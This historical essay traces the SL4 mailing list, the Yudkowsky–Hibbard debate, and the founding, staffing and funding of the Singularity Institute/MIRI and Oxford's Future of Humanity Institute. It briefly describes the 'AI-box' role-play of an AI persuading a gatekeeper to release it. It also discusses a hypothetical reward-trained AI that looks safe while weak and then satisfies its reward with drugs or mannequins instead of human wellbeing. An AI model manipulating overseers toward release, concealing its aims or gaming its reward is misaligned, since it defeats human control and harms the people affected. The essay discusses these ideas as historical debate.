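On his website, Yudkowsky calls everything he produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". This includes the *Plan* and "Creating Friendly AI", so he discards his first long work on safety along with his manifestos for hastening the Singularity. He also argues there that a mind able to modify itself precisely will tend to keep its original motives, so the goals of the first such mind may determine the future. Bostrom's 1998 "track hypothesis" was very similar.

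### Shock levels and SL4

Yudkowsky started SL4 in February 2000, five weeks after publishing the *Plan*. "SL" stood for "shock level", from a scale he had invented to measure how advanced a future a person could contemplate calmly. Someone at Shock Level Two could think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair", as Yudkowsky told the Extropians that October. Someone at Shock Level Four could think about superintelligence and the Singularity just as calmly. The Foresight Institute recommended the scale to its readers in *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, telling them they had probably found their level if the lower ones seemed boring and the higher ones seemed "flaky".

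The shock levels measured how calmly people reacted to future technologies, which made them an odd way to choose people who would later warn about AI. Yudkowsky insisted that knowing about a technology did not count, and he joked that New Agers were at about minus three because pyramids still impressed them. But people used the levels to describe what fascinated them, and he accepted that he should probably revise the definition.

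The scale also did some of the screening that Yudkowsky had done by hand on the Singularitarian list, since someone who found superintelligence absurd had little reason to join. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (2002), he described SL4 as a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" list, and explained that advanced topics took priority over the basics. The Extropians' welcome file had told newcomers much the same thing in 1996.

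A former subscriber writes in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that SL4 split off from the Extropians so that people could talk coherently about "the most shocking stuff". The split was friendly. SL4 held its first online chat, in February 2002, on the Extropy Institute's server. In his "AI-box" experiments, Yudkowsky played an AI trying to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it. The gatekeepers included David McFadzean, who had posted the Extropians' welcome file, and Carl Shulman, who later worked at the Singularity Institute and FHI. Former readers remember SL4 for debates between Yudkowsky and Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose website still hosts a copy of the list's archive.

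The most important difference from the Singularitarian list was that people on SL4 could argue about ethics at length. Most of the dispute described below would have been off topic under the 1999 charter.

### Hibbard's objection

Bill Hibbard worked at the University of Wisconsin's Space Science and Engineering Center. In *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a web page listing his writings, he dates his first paper on intelligent machines to February 2001, two months before the first draft of "Creating Friendly AI". On May 9, 2003, he sent a critique of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), titled *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, to SL4 and another AI list.

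Hibbard thought the institute was ignoring politics. He expected the most powerful AIs to belong to corporations and governments, which would give them values such as profit and military power unless a strong public movement forced them not to. The institute's guidelines for builders left words like "good" and "mistaken" undefined, so a powerful organisation could define them to suit itself. He also objected that an AI would need to be superintelligent before it could apply the institute's definition of friendliness, and until then it would learn from whatever values its programmers had chosen.

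Yudkowsky answered about five hours later. He agreed that the theory was "confessedly incomplete" and found it alarming that he had no full specification. But he thought Hibbard was worried about the wrong people: "There are few people who want to destroy the world on purpose ..." He argued that anyone fighting over who got to give the AI its values was fighting over who got to commit suicide, because the AI would not do what they thought they had told it to.

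Yudkowsky's position had changed greatly since 1998, and to a lesser extent since 2001. "Creating Friendly AI" had relied on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who were most likely to handle the problem. Now, less than two years after the institute had published its own guidelines, he wrote that he knew of none that would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject deeply enough to have written them themselves.

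Yudkowsky's reply was much less convincing about the motives of the people who might build AI. He found it hard to believe that anyone who had truly mastered building a Friendly AI would use it for anything "so small and mean" as profit or power. He had stopped assuming that great intelligence would make a machine good, but he was assuming something similar about its builders. Hibbard's point that companies and governments would want to control the results does not depend on a theory of AI, and Yudkowsky never really answered it.

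Goertzel suggested that the two men were imagining different events. In a "hard takeoff", a radical insight lets one AI improve itself very quickly. In a "soft takeoff", people approach true AI gradually and have time for peer review and regulation. Goertzel expected something in between, a "semi-hard takeoff", which he didn't find very reassuring. Hibbard accepted the distinction and said he expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity. In that time, he thought, the public would notice and demand action, and the American government might even run its own safe-AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

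Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one specific rule, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity. He said no earlier supporter of regulation had been able to do this. Hibbard admitted that he didn't have all the answers about how to regulate, and argued instead from how dangerous he thought AI would be without regulation. That danger is a reason to look for a rule, but it doesn't show that a useful one exists. Yudkowsky's views on regulation had changed very little since the *Principles*, even though his views on machines and morality had changed.

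Hibbard proposed that an AI should value human happiness and learn from it, and that experts should train it to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. On May 29 Yudkowsky replied that a drug would satisfy such a machine, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He argued that the design would appear to work for as long as the AI was too weak to replace people with mannequins, or judged that it would lose the fight. Hibbard answered that only a crude stimulus-response system would behave like that, and that a real intelligence would build a model of the world in which happiness went with family, food, freedom and friends. He wrote that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

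Hibbard's reply is a good one about husbands, but it doesn't show that a machine rewarded for hearing a happy voice would come to care about the person behind the voice. His own feelings for his wife don't come from a single reward of that kind. Yudkowsky's objection applies even to an intelligent machine, which could understand exactly what people mean by happiness and still pursue what its makers had rewarded. But Yudkowsky overreached when he called Hibbard's whole approach "invariably fatal", because he had described one way it could fail and had not shown that it must.

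This step was missing in 1998. Hibbard meant well, had thought about safety for at least two years and wanted the machine to make people happy. Yudkowsky told him that his design would kill everyone anyway, and would look fine until then. Yudkowsky was again developing his ideas by arguing against someone else's definite position, as he had with Max More's comment in the symposium.

Yudkowsky kept using the example. In June 2006 he circulated a draft book chapter on AI risk that criticised Hibbard's proposal, and Hibbard complained on SL4. Yudkowsky explained that many other AI researchers had made similar mistakes, but Hibbard had published his. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky later quoted Hibbard's retort that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any human and that "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces" would not fool it. In December 2012 Hibbard became a research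 associate of the institute he had criticised.

### The list without its founder

By 2004 other members were defending the new view, sometimes against people who sounded like the younger Yudkowsky. That autumn Bostrom shared with SL4 an essay on how evolution could lead to a future of efficient beings without anything worth having. On October 1 Michael Wilson, a British member of the list, answered eight people, including Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in a single message.

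One of the eight, Sebastian Hagen, wanted to pursue "whatever has objective moral relevance". He didn't know what that was, so he planned to get more intelligence applied to finding out. He added that he could ignore the possibility that nothing had objective moral relevance, because then his actions wouldn't matter. Yudkowsky had made nearly the same wager in 1997. Wilson replied that the universe had no desires built into it for anyone to discover, and that rational minds would probably regard an agent with Hagen's goals as "a time bomb". Wilson also told another member, who thought the future was too open-ended to control, that the "let's just create a Singularity and see what happens" attitude was "deprecated", a programmer's word for something people should stop using.

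Wilson disagreed with parts of Yudkowsky's recent proposal for "collective volition", in which an AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. Yudkowsky thought that, for ethical reasons, the programmers should not look inside this process or interfere with it. Wilson thought this was unworkable because the programmers would need many trial runs and would inevitably glimpse the possible futures. He also worried that a person's improved self might lose something the original valued without either of them noticing.

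The old race with nanotechnology looked different too. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky had wanted to build AI quickly because nanotechnology was deadly. Now part of the worry about nanotechnology was that it would make AI too easy to build. A member named Randall Randall said he would prefer nanotechnology to arrive before AI. Wilson worried that it would bring enormous computing power, and that the more of it people had, the less they would need to understand to produce an unfriendly AI, until "hopeful fools" could wipe out the world from a basement.

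Arguments for speed persisted. In another exchange, Yudkowsky paraphrased Goertzel as thinking that programmers would learn about AI morality by raising a young AI and could not work it all out in advance. In 2008 Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, made a related objection in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, one of Yudkowsky's autobiographical posts. Legg wrote that someone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete design would probably miss important things, and would also take so long that another team would build a powerful AI first. He was told that there was "no point in getting there faster" unless he knew his plan led to a good outcome.

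## Who founded, ran and paid for the Singularity Institute?

Goertzel, who had argued much the same thing, was the Singularity Institute's director of research when Legg made that objection in 2008. Yudkowsky worked there as a research fellow, a title he had used since 2000, and did not become chair of the board until 2023. Other people did most of the hiring, fundraising and conference organising. Several of the institute's advisers held posts in other transhumanist groups.

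### Three founders and a gathering in Palo Alto

Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986, according to EA Forum's *Foresight Institute*. It focused mainly on nanotechnology, but by 2000 its supporters, some of them Extropians, were also discussing AI, uploading and life extension. Foresight held an annual weekend for its supporters, which gave people who otherwise argued by email a rare chance to meet in person.

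The gathering in Palo Alto on May 19–21, 2000, had the theme "Confronting Singularity", and the organisers expected 200 people. In Foresight Institute's *Engines of Creation 2000* (2000), they disagreed with those who thought the world after the Singularity was unknowable, and promised to explore how people could shape it "by influencing initial conditions". Bostrom had made a similar argument in Hanson's symposium. There were few lectures. People met in workshops of 10, 25 or 80, and anyone could add a session on a subject the organisers had missed.

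Yudkowsky rushed to finish the second version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" in time for the Foresight gathering. The day before it opened, he told the Extropians in a message titled *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (Yudkowsky, 2000) that he would bring the paper if he could manage to print it. He signed the message as a member of the Extropy Institute and a Senior Associate of Foresight.

The usual account is that he discussed starting an institute at the gathering with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Stoeckel, who later took the name Atkins. Foresight's programme can't confirm a private conversation, but the timing fits, since the three incorporated the institute within ten weeks. According to *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article on the institute, at least the two men had already met on the Extropians list, where both had been active for several years.

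The same article dates the founding to July 22, 2000, and leaves out Stoeckel. An early page on the institute's website, quoted by Timelines, gives July 27 and names all three founders. The institute's page is the better source on both points. Yudkowsky was 20 at the time. The founders registered the institute as a non-profit in Georgia, where it stayed for its first few years.

In an email that September, someone asked whether the purpose was to "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky replied, "We're here to build the superintelligence." Atkins quoted the answer in a message he signed as the institute's director.

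The institute could not offer donors a tax deduction until the following spring. On April 8, 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) told the Extropians in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* that it was now a public charity and would take donations by cheque or PayPal. The Foresight Institute passed on the news in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. It gave the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching a seed AI, and reminded readers about a Singularity discussion group at that weekend's gathering. Foresight had therefore become a way to find supporters as well as a place for the founders to talk.

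### What the Atkinses did and gave

Brian Atkins was a director from the beginning, and both Atkinses were still among the institute's five directors in early 2008. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a later copy of the Wikipedia article, lists them as founders alongside Yudkowsky.

It is harder to establish how much money they gave. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists lifetime donations, but only from people who gave at least $5,000 and agreed to be named. They aren't on the list, but they may have given less than that or may not have agreed to be named.

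The institute's tax returns contain one indirect clue about who paid for Yudkowsky's research. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's review of the returns from 2002 to 2009, found that the institute paid him through research grants until 2005. The returns noted that no "public funds" went into these grants because he was also an officer. If "public funds" meant donations from the public, somebody close to the institute was probably paying for his research, and the Atkinses are obvious candidates. But the phrase could also have meant government money, in which case the note doesn't help identify who paid. The first reading is also hard to reconcile, at least for 2004, with the institute openly asking supporters that May to fund a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky.

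The evidence that the Atkinses founded and governed the institute is better than the evidence of what they paid for, though some later accounts call them funders instead of founders.

### The people who ran it

The institute's first software project was Flare, a programming language meant to suit a seed AI. Work began in July 2001 under Dmitriy Myshkin, and the institute formally cancelled it in 2003. In April of that year, Yudkowsky wrote on SL4 that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers".

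The institute found its director first. Tyler Emerson, who had helped organise a futurist conference at Stanford called Accelerating Change, took the job in March 2004 and became the institute's second full-time employee. Emerson (2004), published in the institute's first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, introduced Michael Anissimov, who had volunteered for two years, as advocacy director. In June Michael Wilson, who was active on SL4, became the second official researcher.

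Emerson's bulletin also shows that the institute worked closely with other transhumanist groups. It carried an endorsement from Sandberg and announced that the institute was sponsoring that year's TransVision, the annual conference of the World Transhumanist Association. The speakers were to include Bostrom, the association's chair, and Natasha Vita-More, president of the Extropy Institute.

In October 2004 the institute set up an advisory board made up of Bostrom and Peterson. Ray Kurzweil and Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner for research to end ageing, joined later that year. Bostrom was therefore advising Yudkowsky's institute before FHI opened. Advisers sometimes do little more than lend their names, so the list is weak evidence of who shaped the institute's work. It is better evidence of who was willing to associate publicly with whom, and it makes it hard to present Yudkowsky and Bostrom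 as having reached the problem of AI risk separately.

In February 2005 the institute moved from Georgia to Silicon Valley, where dozens of its donors and supporters lived. Emerson moved to Sunnyvale and Yudkowsky to Santa Clara. Anissimov followed in August and began working full-time.

Goertzel became director of research in 2007. The next year the institute gave a grant to help start OpenCog, an open-source project to build an AGI, and Goertzel's company Novamente donated software it had been developing since 2001. Google funded eleven interns to work on OpenCog in the summer of 2008. The arrangement was odd because Yudkowsky was telling readers that nobody should build an AGI without knowing how to make it safe, while his employer was helping to fund an open-source attempt to build one. Emerson left in early 2009, the institute turned away from OpenCog, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010.

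Michael Vassar took over as president in February 2009. That November an intern, Amy Willey, uncovered a theft by two former employees. The institute reported losses of $118,803, nearly a fifth of its receipts for the year. It made Willey chief compliance officer a month later and chief operating officer the following April.

Vassar wanted to work on much more than AI. When Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, interviewed staff in February 2011, the first activity they described was Vassar's plan for a panel of experts to sort out the research on subjects such as diet. Karnofsky (2011) also recorded salaries of about $60,000 for Vassar and about $80,000 for Yudkowsky. This is some evidence for the founder-centred account, since the institute paid Yudkowsky, its best-known researcher, more than its president, and had once raised money specifically so that he could keep working.

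Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November. Vassar left in 2012 to start a medical company. According to Timelines, people later credited Muehlhauser with making the institute more professional and improving its reputation with donors.

### Following the money

The institute was tiny when Emerson joined. The donors he listed for March and April 2004 gave a total of roughly $9,000, including $7,000 from Edwin Evans. Five people gave monthly, from $10 to $150 each. At the end of the year the institute had about $32,000.

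A year later Peter Thiel offered to match donations dollar for dollar, up to $100,000. The offer ran from December 20, 2005 to February 19, 2006, and donors used all of it. In 2010 five other supporters offered the same amount, according to Discover's *Singularity Institute Research Challenge*. The Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, then joined Evans in matching $125,000. MIRI announced that donors had met that challenge too, which brought in $250,000 altogether.

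| Year | Donor | Amount | Link to the network | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Edwin Evans | $7,000 | Later chaired the institute's board | Emerson |
| 2005–06 | Peter Thiel | Matched $100,000 | Became an adviser in February 2006 | Timelines |
| 2007 | Peter Thiel | $125,000 | Already an adviser | *SIAI* |
| 2007 | Robert F. Zahra Jr | $123,000 | Unclear | *SIAI* |
| 2007 | Brian Cartmell | $75,000 | Cartmell Holdings was a partner in the 2008 Singularity Summit | *SIAI* |
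| 2010 | Evans, Rolf Nelson, Henrik Jonsson, Jason Joachim and Robert Lecnik | Offered to match $100,000 | Evans and Joachim were donors by 2004; Nelson and Jonsson co-wrote papers with institute researchers in 2009 | Discover |
| About 2010 | Peter Thiel | $250,000 | Adviser since 2006 | Karnofsky |
| 2010–11 | Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans | Matched $125,000 | Tallinn was a new donor | MIRI |

The institute also ran a $400,000 matching challenge in 2007, which Thiel did not fund alone. The announcement, quoted by Fight Aging!, thanks several "matching fund donors", and the tax returns show that Thiel donated $125,000 that year. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) described the challenge as "backed by" him, and Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* described it as funded by him.

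That was 39% of the three big gifts in 2007. Those gifts made up most of the institute's donations, so his share of total income must have been somewhat smaller. Staff told Karnofsky that the institute had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000 in the year before February 2011, including $250,000 from Thiel, which would make his share between 36% and 50%. They seem to have underestimated their income. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which compiles data from tax filings, shows revenue of $914,898 for 2010, which would reduce his share to about 27%. The two periods overlap but don't match exactly, and the staff gave only rough estimates. Thiel was probably supplying between a quarter and a half of the institute's income, which is a lot for one donor.

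The outsider who reviewed the tax returns was surprised by how much the institute relied on a few large donations, having expected many small ones from enthusiasts. But some of the enthusiasts became large donors. Evans has given $639,196, and ProPublica's records list him as chair of the board for most of the period from 2014 to 2022. Mikko Rauhala, who gave $1,200 in the spring of 2004, had given a total of $67,851 by April 2026. A Sebastian Hagen, presumably the Hagen whom Wilson answered on SL4 in 2004, has given $150,209, slightly more than Cartmell.

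Thiel's foundation gave $1,627,000 in total and Tallinn has given $1,631,447, though MIRI's figures for recent donors such as Tallinn include matching money that their gifts attracted. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that came later, gave $15.9 million. These lifetime totals understate the importance of the early supporters, who gave when nobody else was funding the institute.

The latest version of MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* adds two donors to the largest ones on MIRI's earlier list. They are an anonymous cryptocurrency investor who gave in 2026 and Richard Schwall, who founded a group called Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens. Neither entry identifies a new backer from the institute's first decade.

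Thiel supported other transhumanist bodies. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* describes an event where he introduced wealthy guests to eight organisations, including the Singularity Institute, Foresight, de Grey's SENS Foundation and Humanity Plus, the renamed World Transhumanist Association. His foundation promised to match each guest's gifts up to $1,000 per organisation. The reporter guessed that about 200 people were there, so the foundation would have had to give at most about $1.6 million.

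### The Singularity Summits

The first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford on May 13, 2006. Thiel's first matching offer had ended three months earlier, so the Summit can't have brought him to the institute. Klein (2008), in *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)*, names Emerson, Kurzweil and Thiel as its founders. Emerson described it as his own creation in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, where he spoke of the need for wider discussion, "which is why I have created the summit".

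*Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, an announcement on SL4, lists many familiar speakers, including Bostrom, Drexler, Peterson, More and Yudkowsky. They now shared a programme with the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson and Sebastian Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory and whose team had just won a $2 million race for driverless cars. On SL4, by contrast, Yudkowsky had mostly been writing to people who had chosen to join a mailing list about superintelligence.

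The 2008 Summit, in San Jose, had 500 places. Kurzweil and Intel's chief technology officer, Justin Rattner, gave the keynotes, and Vinge and Minsky were also on the programme. Minsky had sent nothing to Hanson's email symposium ten years earlier, but evidently found a conference with an audience, journalists and other famous speakers more appealing. The partners that year included Thiel's investment firm Clarium Capital, Cartmell Holdings, Foresight and Novamente, so some of the institute's donors and staff also supported the event through their own companies.

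Emerson once hoped to find $10,000 to match donations for Yudkowsky's salary. The 2007 Summit alone cost $101,577. According to the review *SIAI*, the Summit was free until 2008, but the 2007 announcement lists tickets at $50 and should take precedence because it dates from the time. By 2010 the event was making a small profit. The institute's programme income, which the review attributes entirely to the Summit, reached $282,134 in 2011, or 30% of its revenue.

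It is harder to show that the audience took the danger of AI seriously. In June 2010, Karnofsky wrote in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) that the institute didn't seem to him a good use of donors' money, but that the risks deserved serious discussion and he would attend the Summit to learn more. In the interview the following February, he told the staff that many impressive people were "loosely connected" with them, for instance as Summit speakers, but that few explicitly endorsed the institute's mission or its ability to carry it out.

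The staff cited Thiel and Tallinn in reply. They said Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to their ideas, and had found nobody. This is much stronger evidence that he was persuaded than a place on a conference programme would be, although it comes from people who wanted Karnofsky's approval. It also suggests that the Summit was useful mainly for introductions. A technologist could attend out of curiosity about the Singularity, meet someone from the institute and argue seriously about its ideas later.

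The institute gave up the Summit after the seventh, in October 2012. That December, Singularity University, a separate organisation, announced that it had acquired the event. Joshua Fox, a donor, approved of the sale because he thought the Summit had always been "off-topic" for the institute. The price isn't clear. Summaries of the institute's tax filings show $332,324 from asset sales in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013 but don't specify which assets, and Singularity University also ended up with the web address singularity.org.

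### A new name and four missions

On January 30, 2013, the Singularity Institute announced that it had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In April, Muehlhauser explained that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. The institute no longer ran the Summit, so it had less reason to keep a name that many people associated with Kurzweil's forecasts.

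The mission had been changing for longer. On its tax returns for 2000 to 2006, the institute gave its main purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". This supports Watkins's claim that the institute began as an attempt to build a superhuman machine. The word "Friendly" may not reflect what the three founders had in mind in July 2000, because the return for that year was probably completed in 2001, when Yudkowsky was writing "Creating Friendly AI".

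In his 2004 bulletin, Emerson still wanted both speed and safety. He wrote that the way to accelerate the Singularity was to accelerate AI, and that the institute was ready to start recruiting a team to build the world's first AGI. But it would not begin any project that might pose an existential risk until someone had "proven that the net result will be a positive one for all of humanity". Taken literally, that condition would have stopped almost any AI company since.

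In 2007, the institute's mission was to "develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", support research and build a community of researchers. Goertzel arrived that year, and the wording suited someone who wanted to start building. In 2010, the year he stepped down, the institute changed its purpose to developing "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, and for the first time included the aim of improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology.

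In 2013 the purpose became "To ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact". Most of the new mission concerned research, raising awareness and giving advice, none of which required writing an AI program. The last item still allowed the institute to build a superhuman intelligence itself, "as necessary", provided that the intelligence had "humane, stable goals".

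## Who founded, staffed and paid for the Future of Humanity Institute?

Bostrom founded FHI at Oxford in 2005 with help from a medical ethicist and money from a computing entrepreneur. Neither of them seems to have come from the Extropians list. By then, Bostrom had helped start two transhumanist organisations and had spent seven years trying to make their ideas acceptable in universities.

### Making transhumanism respectable

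In February 1998, while writing a doctorate at the London School of Economics, Bostrom told the Extropians about the new World Transhumanist Association, whose aim was "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline" (Bostrom 1998, *Announcement*). It would publish a journal, hold conferences and make the public aware of the benefits of future technologies, "but also the risks". Membership was free, and Bostrom was still looking for someone to design a logo. His co-founder, David Pearce, is a British utilitarian who wants to use technology to abolish suffering in humans and other animals. Bostrom's email signature linked to a page on Pearce's website.

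Seven years later, in *A history of transhumanist thought*, Bostrom (2005) was more open about the older movement's faults. He wrote that the association was meant to develop a "more mature and academically respectable form of transhumanism", without the "cultishness" that critics had seen in some earlier gatherings, and to welcome people of any politics. The sociologist James Hughes, who became the association's secretary in 2001, was harsher. In *The Politics of Transhumanism*, Hughes (2001) wrote that the movement had grown out of "white, male, affluent, American Internet culture" and generally shared its militant libertarianism, while some people in the association were building a liberal democratic alternative. Both men were running the new organisation, so they had some reason to make the old one look narrow.

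In practice the association began with the same people. Bostrom recruited for it on the Extropians list, where he also drafted its main document, the Transhumanist FAQ. In July 1998 he posted the opening questions (Bostrom 1998, *FAQ*) and asked for "quotable one-liners and full answers", which everyone could reuse as "common intellectual property". More than fifty people commented on drafts, and Max More, Pearce, Sandberg and the disability rights activist Kathryn Aegis contributed major parts of the text.

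Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins also contributed to the first version of the World Transhumanist Association's *Transhumanist FAQ*, before they founded the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky later helped Bostrom edit the whole second version, which Bostrom finished in October 2003. By then close to a hundred people had worked on the text, according to the FAQ itself.

The 1996 welcome file for the Extropians list had mentioned AI but not its risks. Bostrom's draft included the possibility of extinction in its definition of transhumanism. After describing superhuman AI, the end of ageing and lifelong happiness, he added that the same developments "could mean that intelligent life will go extinct". The FAQ also had questions about dangers and superintelligence suggested by Michael Nielsen, the physicist who discussed an AI takeover in Hanson's symposium a few weeks later.

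For its first few years the association was little more than a website and some mailing lists. Hughes gave it a constitution, incorporated it as a non-profit and built up local groups. By 2005 it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries, and all their work was voluntary. In 2004 Hughes and Bostrom founded a think tank, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, to promote "the ethical use of technology to expand human capacities". Neither its name nor its motto includes the word "transhumanism", though the motto comes close to defining it.

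Transhumanism never became an academic discipline, but the association's journal, which transhumanists had set up for themselves, had a more lasting effect. In 2002 the journal, by then renamed the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, published Bostrom's article on existential risks. This was the first time the concept for which FHI became best known appeared in print.

### Savulescu, Martin and the dinners

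Bostrom arrived at Oxford in 2003 on a British Academy fellowship. Julian Savulescu, who had trained in medicine and philosophy, was already there. He had held the Uehiro Chair in Practical Ethics since 2002 and founded the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics in 2003, according to Munk Debates' *Julian Savulescu*. Savulescu had reached some of the same conclusions as the transhumanists through medical ethics. For instance, he argued that parents choosing between embryos should pick the child likely to have the best life.

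In 2005 James Martin, an author who had made his fortune in information technology, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. The money created the James Martin 21st Century School, a group of research institutes that included FHI. Martin thought the 21st century would "make or break" humanity. According to *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Savulescu had told Bostrom that Martin was planning to pay for research on the future at Oxford, and Bostrom had taken his case to the university's development office.

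People at FHI used to explain Martin's interest with the story of a captivating dinner. Tom Ough has published two versions of it. His magazine article, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, says that Bostrom sat next to Martin at one of Oxford's dinners for its biggest donors. His book, *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, mentions only a general habit of seating donors beside interesting academics, and a footnote adds that Bostrom can't remember which dinner happened when. Martin died in 2013 and can no longer confirm either version.

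Martin had already decided to fund work of this kind, and Bostrom knew about it and applied, so the story about a dinner isn't needed to explain the gift to FHI. The two men very probably did dine together at some point, and Martin liked Bostrom enough to feature him in a documentary.

Records from the time support the outline of this account. The Future of Humanity Institute described itself on its first web page, then still under construction, as part of Martin's school and named Bostrom as director. *Nick Bostrom—CV* also lists a 2005–2006 fellowship at the James Martin Institute for Science and Civilization, a separate body at Oxford.

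The best evidence for Savulescu's part is a June 2006 newsletter from BEP, his own programme on the ethics of stem cells, cloning and genetics, for which he had obtained money from Martin's school. BEP (2006) described FHI as its "fellow James Martin Project". The two groups had shared a weekly graduate seminar since the previous autumn and were planning a joint launch conference for October. Savulescu and Bostrom were also preparing a book on human enhancement together. These ties make it easy to believe that Savulescu told Bostrom about the money, but they do not prove it.

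Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute's final report, names Bostrom as founder but also writes that Martin's role "cannot be overstated". FHI was legally part of the Faculty of Philosophy, as it stated in a 2008 job advertisement, *Vacancy*, but in practice its home was the Uehiro Centre. Sandberg recalls that FHI grew up "inside and alongside" the centre and that the two shared offices in Littlegate House for years. The centre had an established chair in ethics and probably did more to make Bostrom's subject respectable than the association's journal had.

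FHI's first web page also shows how Bostrom had adapted transhumanism. The 1998 draft of the FAQ described it as the philosophy of using technology to overcome biological limits and "transform the human condition". The web page turned that aim into a research question, saying that FHI would study how technology might "transform the human condition". It did not use the word "transhumanism".

### The first staff

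Martin's initial grant was enough to pay a few people for three years. Sandberg, one of the first people Bostrom hired, had a doctorate in computational neuroscience and had just finished working on an exhibition about the brain. In July 2005 he explained some neuroscience to a panel of faculty staff, told them he could also design websites, and got the job. He started in January 2006 and moved into the moral philosopher Derek Parfit's house, where Bostrom had the master bedroom and collected the other lodgers' rent.

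The other early researchers came from academic philosophy and neighbouring fields. According to *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, Rebecca Roache joined in 2006 to study the ethics of human enhancement. That December, Rafaela Hillerbrand joined to work on decisions under risk and uncertainty, and Nicholas Shackel to work on theoretical ethics. Bostrom thanked none of the three in either version of the FAQ. Because so many Extropians helped with the FAQ, this is decent evidence, though not proof, that the three had never read the mailing lists.

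Bostrom couldn't simply have hired his friends. The institute advertised its posts to academics in the ordinary way. One notice, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Job Announcement*, invited applications from any philosophical, scientific or economic field for a post that paid at least £25,889 a year and ended in June 2009. Sandberg writes that academics from outside the institute sat on the appointment panels, so some of the people FHI hired had to have work that other academics could understand. FHI would have found it very difficult to give a research post to someone who had never been to university, as an independent charity like the Singularity Institute could.

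Robin Hanson was a research associate at FHI, not a salaried employee. It is unclear when Eric Drexler joined. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* calls him "another early hire", but the *Timeline*, which was meant to include every research fellow, doesn't list him among those who joined between 2006 and 2010. He was taking part in FHI seminars by May 2012. He may have joined before most of the roughly 40 people who worked there at its peak, but he didn't help start the institute.

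*The Anti-Catastrophe League* also counts Toby Ord among Bostrom's "first selections", but he too is missing from the *Timeline*'s early hires. Ord came from a different network. He had moved from computer science to philosophy, and Peter Singer's arguments about global poverty had persuaded him to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance. In 2009 he co-founded the charity Giving What We Can, which helped start the effective altruism movement.

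Ord was working with Bostrom well before that. In 2006 they published the "reversal test" for people who think it would be bad to make humans cleverer. Such a person should ask whether it would be good to make humans less clever. Anyone who rejects both changes needs to explain why the present level is the best one, and if they can't, they may simply be attached to the way things are. The argument supports the case for enhancement, but readers don't have to be transhumanists to follow it.

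So of the first four research fellows, only Sandberg clearly came from the Extropian network, although the director and the institute's best-known associate did too. The network also remained useful for recruitment. Someone forwarded an advertisement for a fellowship on machine superintelligence to the Extropians' successor list (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2012, *Oxford*). Sandberg was still posting vacancies there almost ten years after he joined the institute (Sandberg, 2015, *Job openings on AI and xrisk at FHI*).

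### Enhancement first, AI later

AI was a minor item in FHI's original plans. Its first web page sets out four research programmes. Two concern human enhancement, including how to improve people's thinking, health, mood and lifespan, and what the public would think of it. The programme on global catastrophic risks doesn't mention AI, which appears only once, as an example alongside molecular manufacturing in the programme on future technologies.

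The first major project, ENHANCE, was also about enhancement. The European Union funded it from 2006 to 2008, and in it FHI and the Uehiro Centre studied ways of improving human cognition. Bostrom and Sandberg's 2009 review of the subject was the institute's most-cited article by 2011. Sandberg recalls that the staff tried to produce the promised "deliverables" while keeping some time for the questions they really cared about. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute's members produced 40 journal papers and five books, and had 32 more papers in preparation.

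The institute did some of this work mainly for the funding. Sandberg quotes an online comment by a member of the institute, who complained that without enough private donors they had to "chase academic funding pots" and do less relevant research in return. The member worried that potential donors would see that research and decide not to give.

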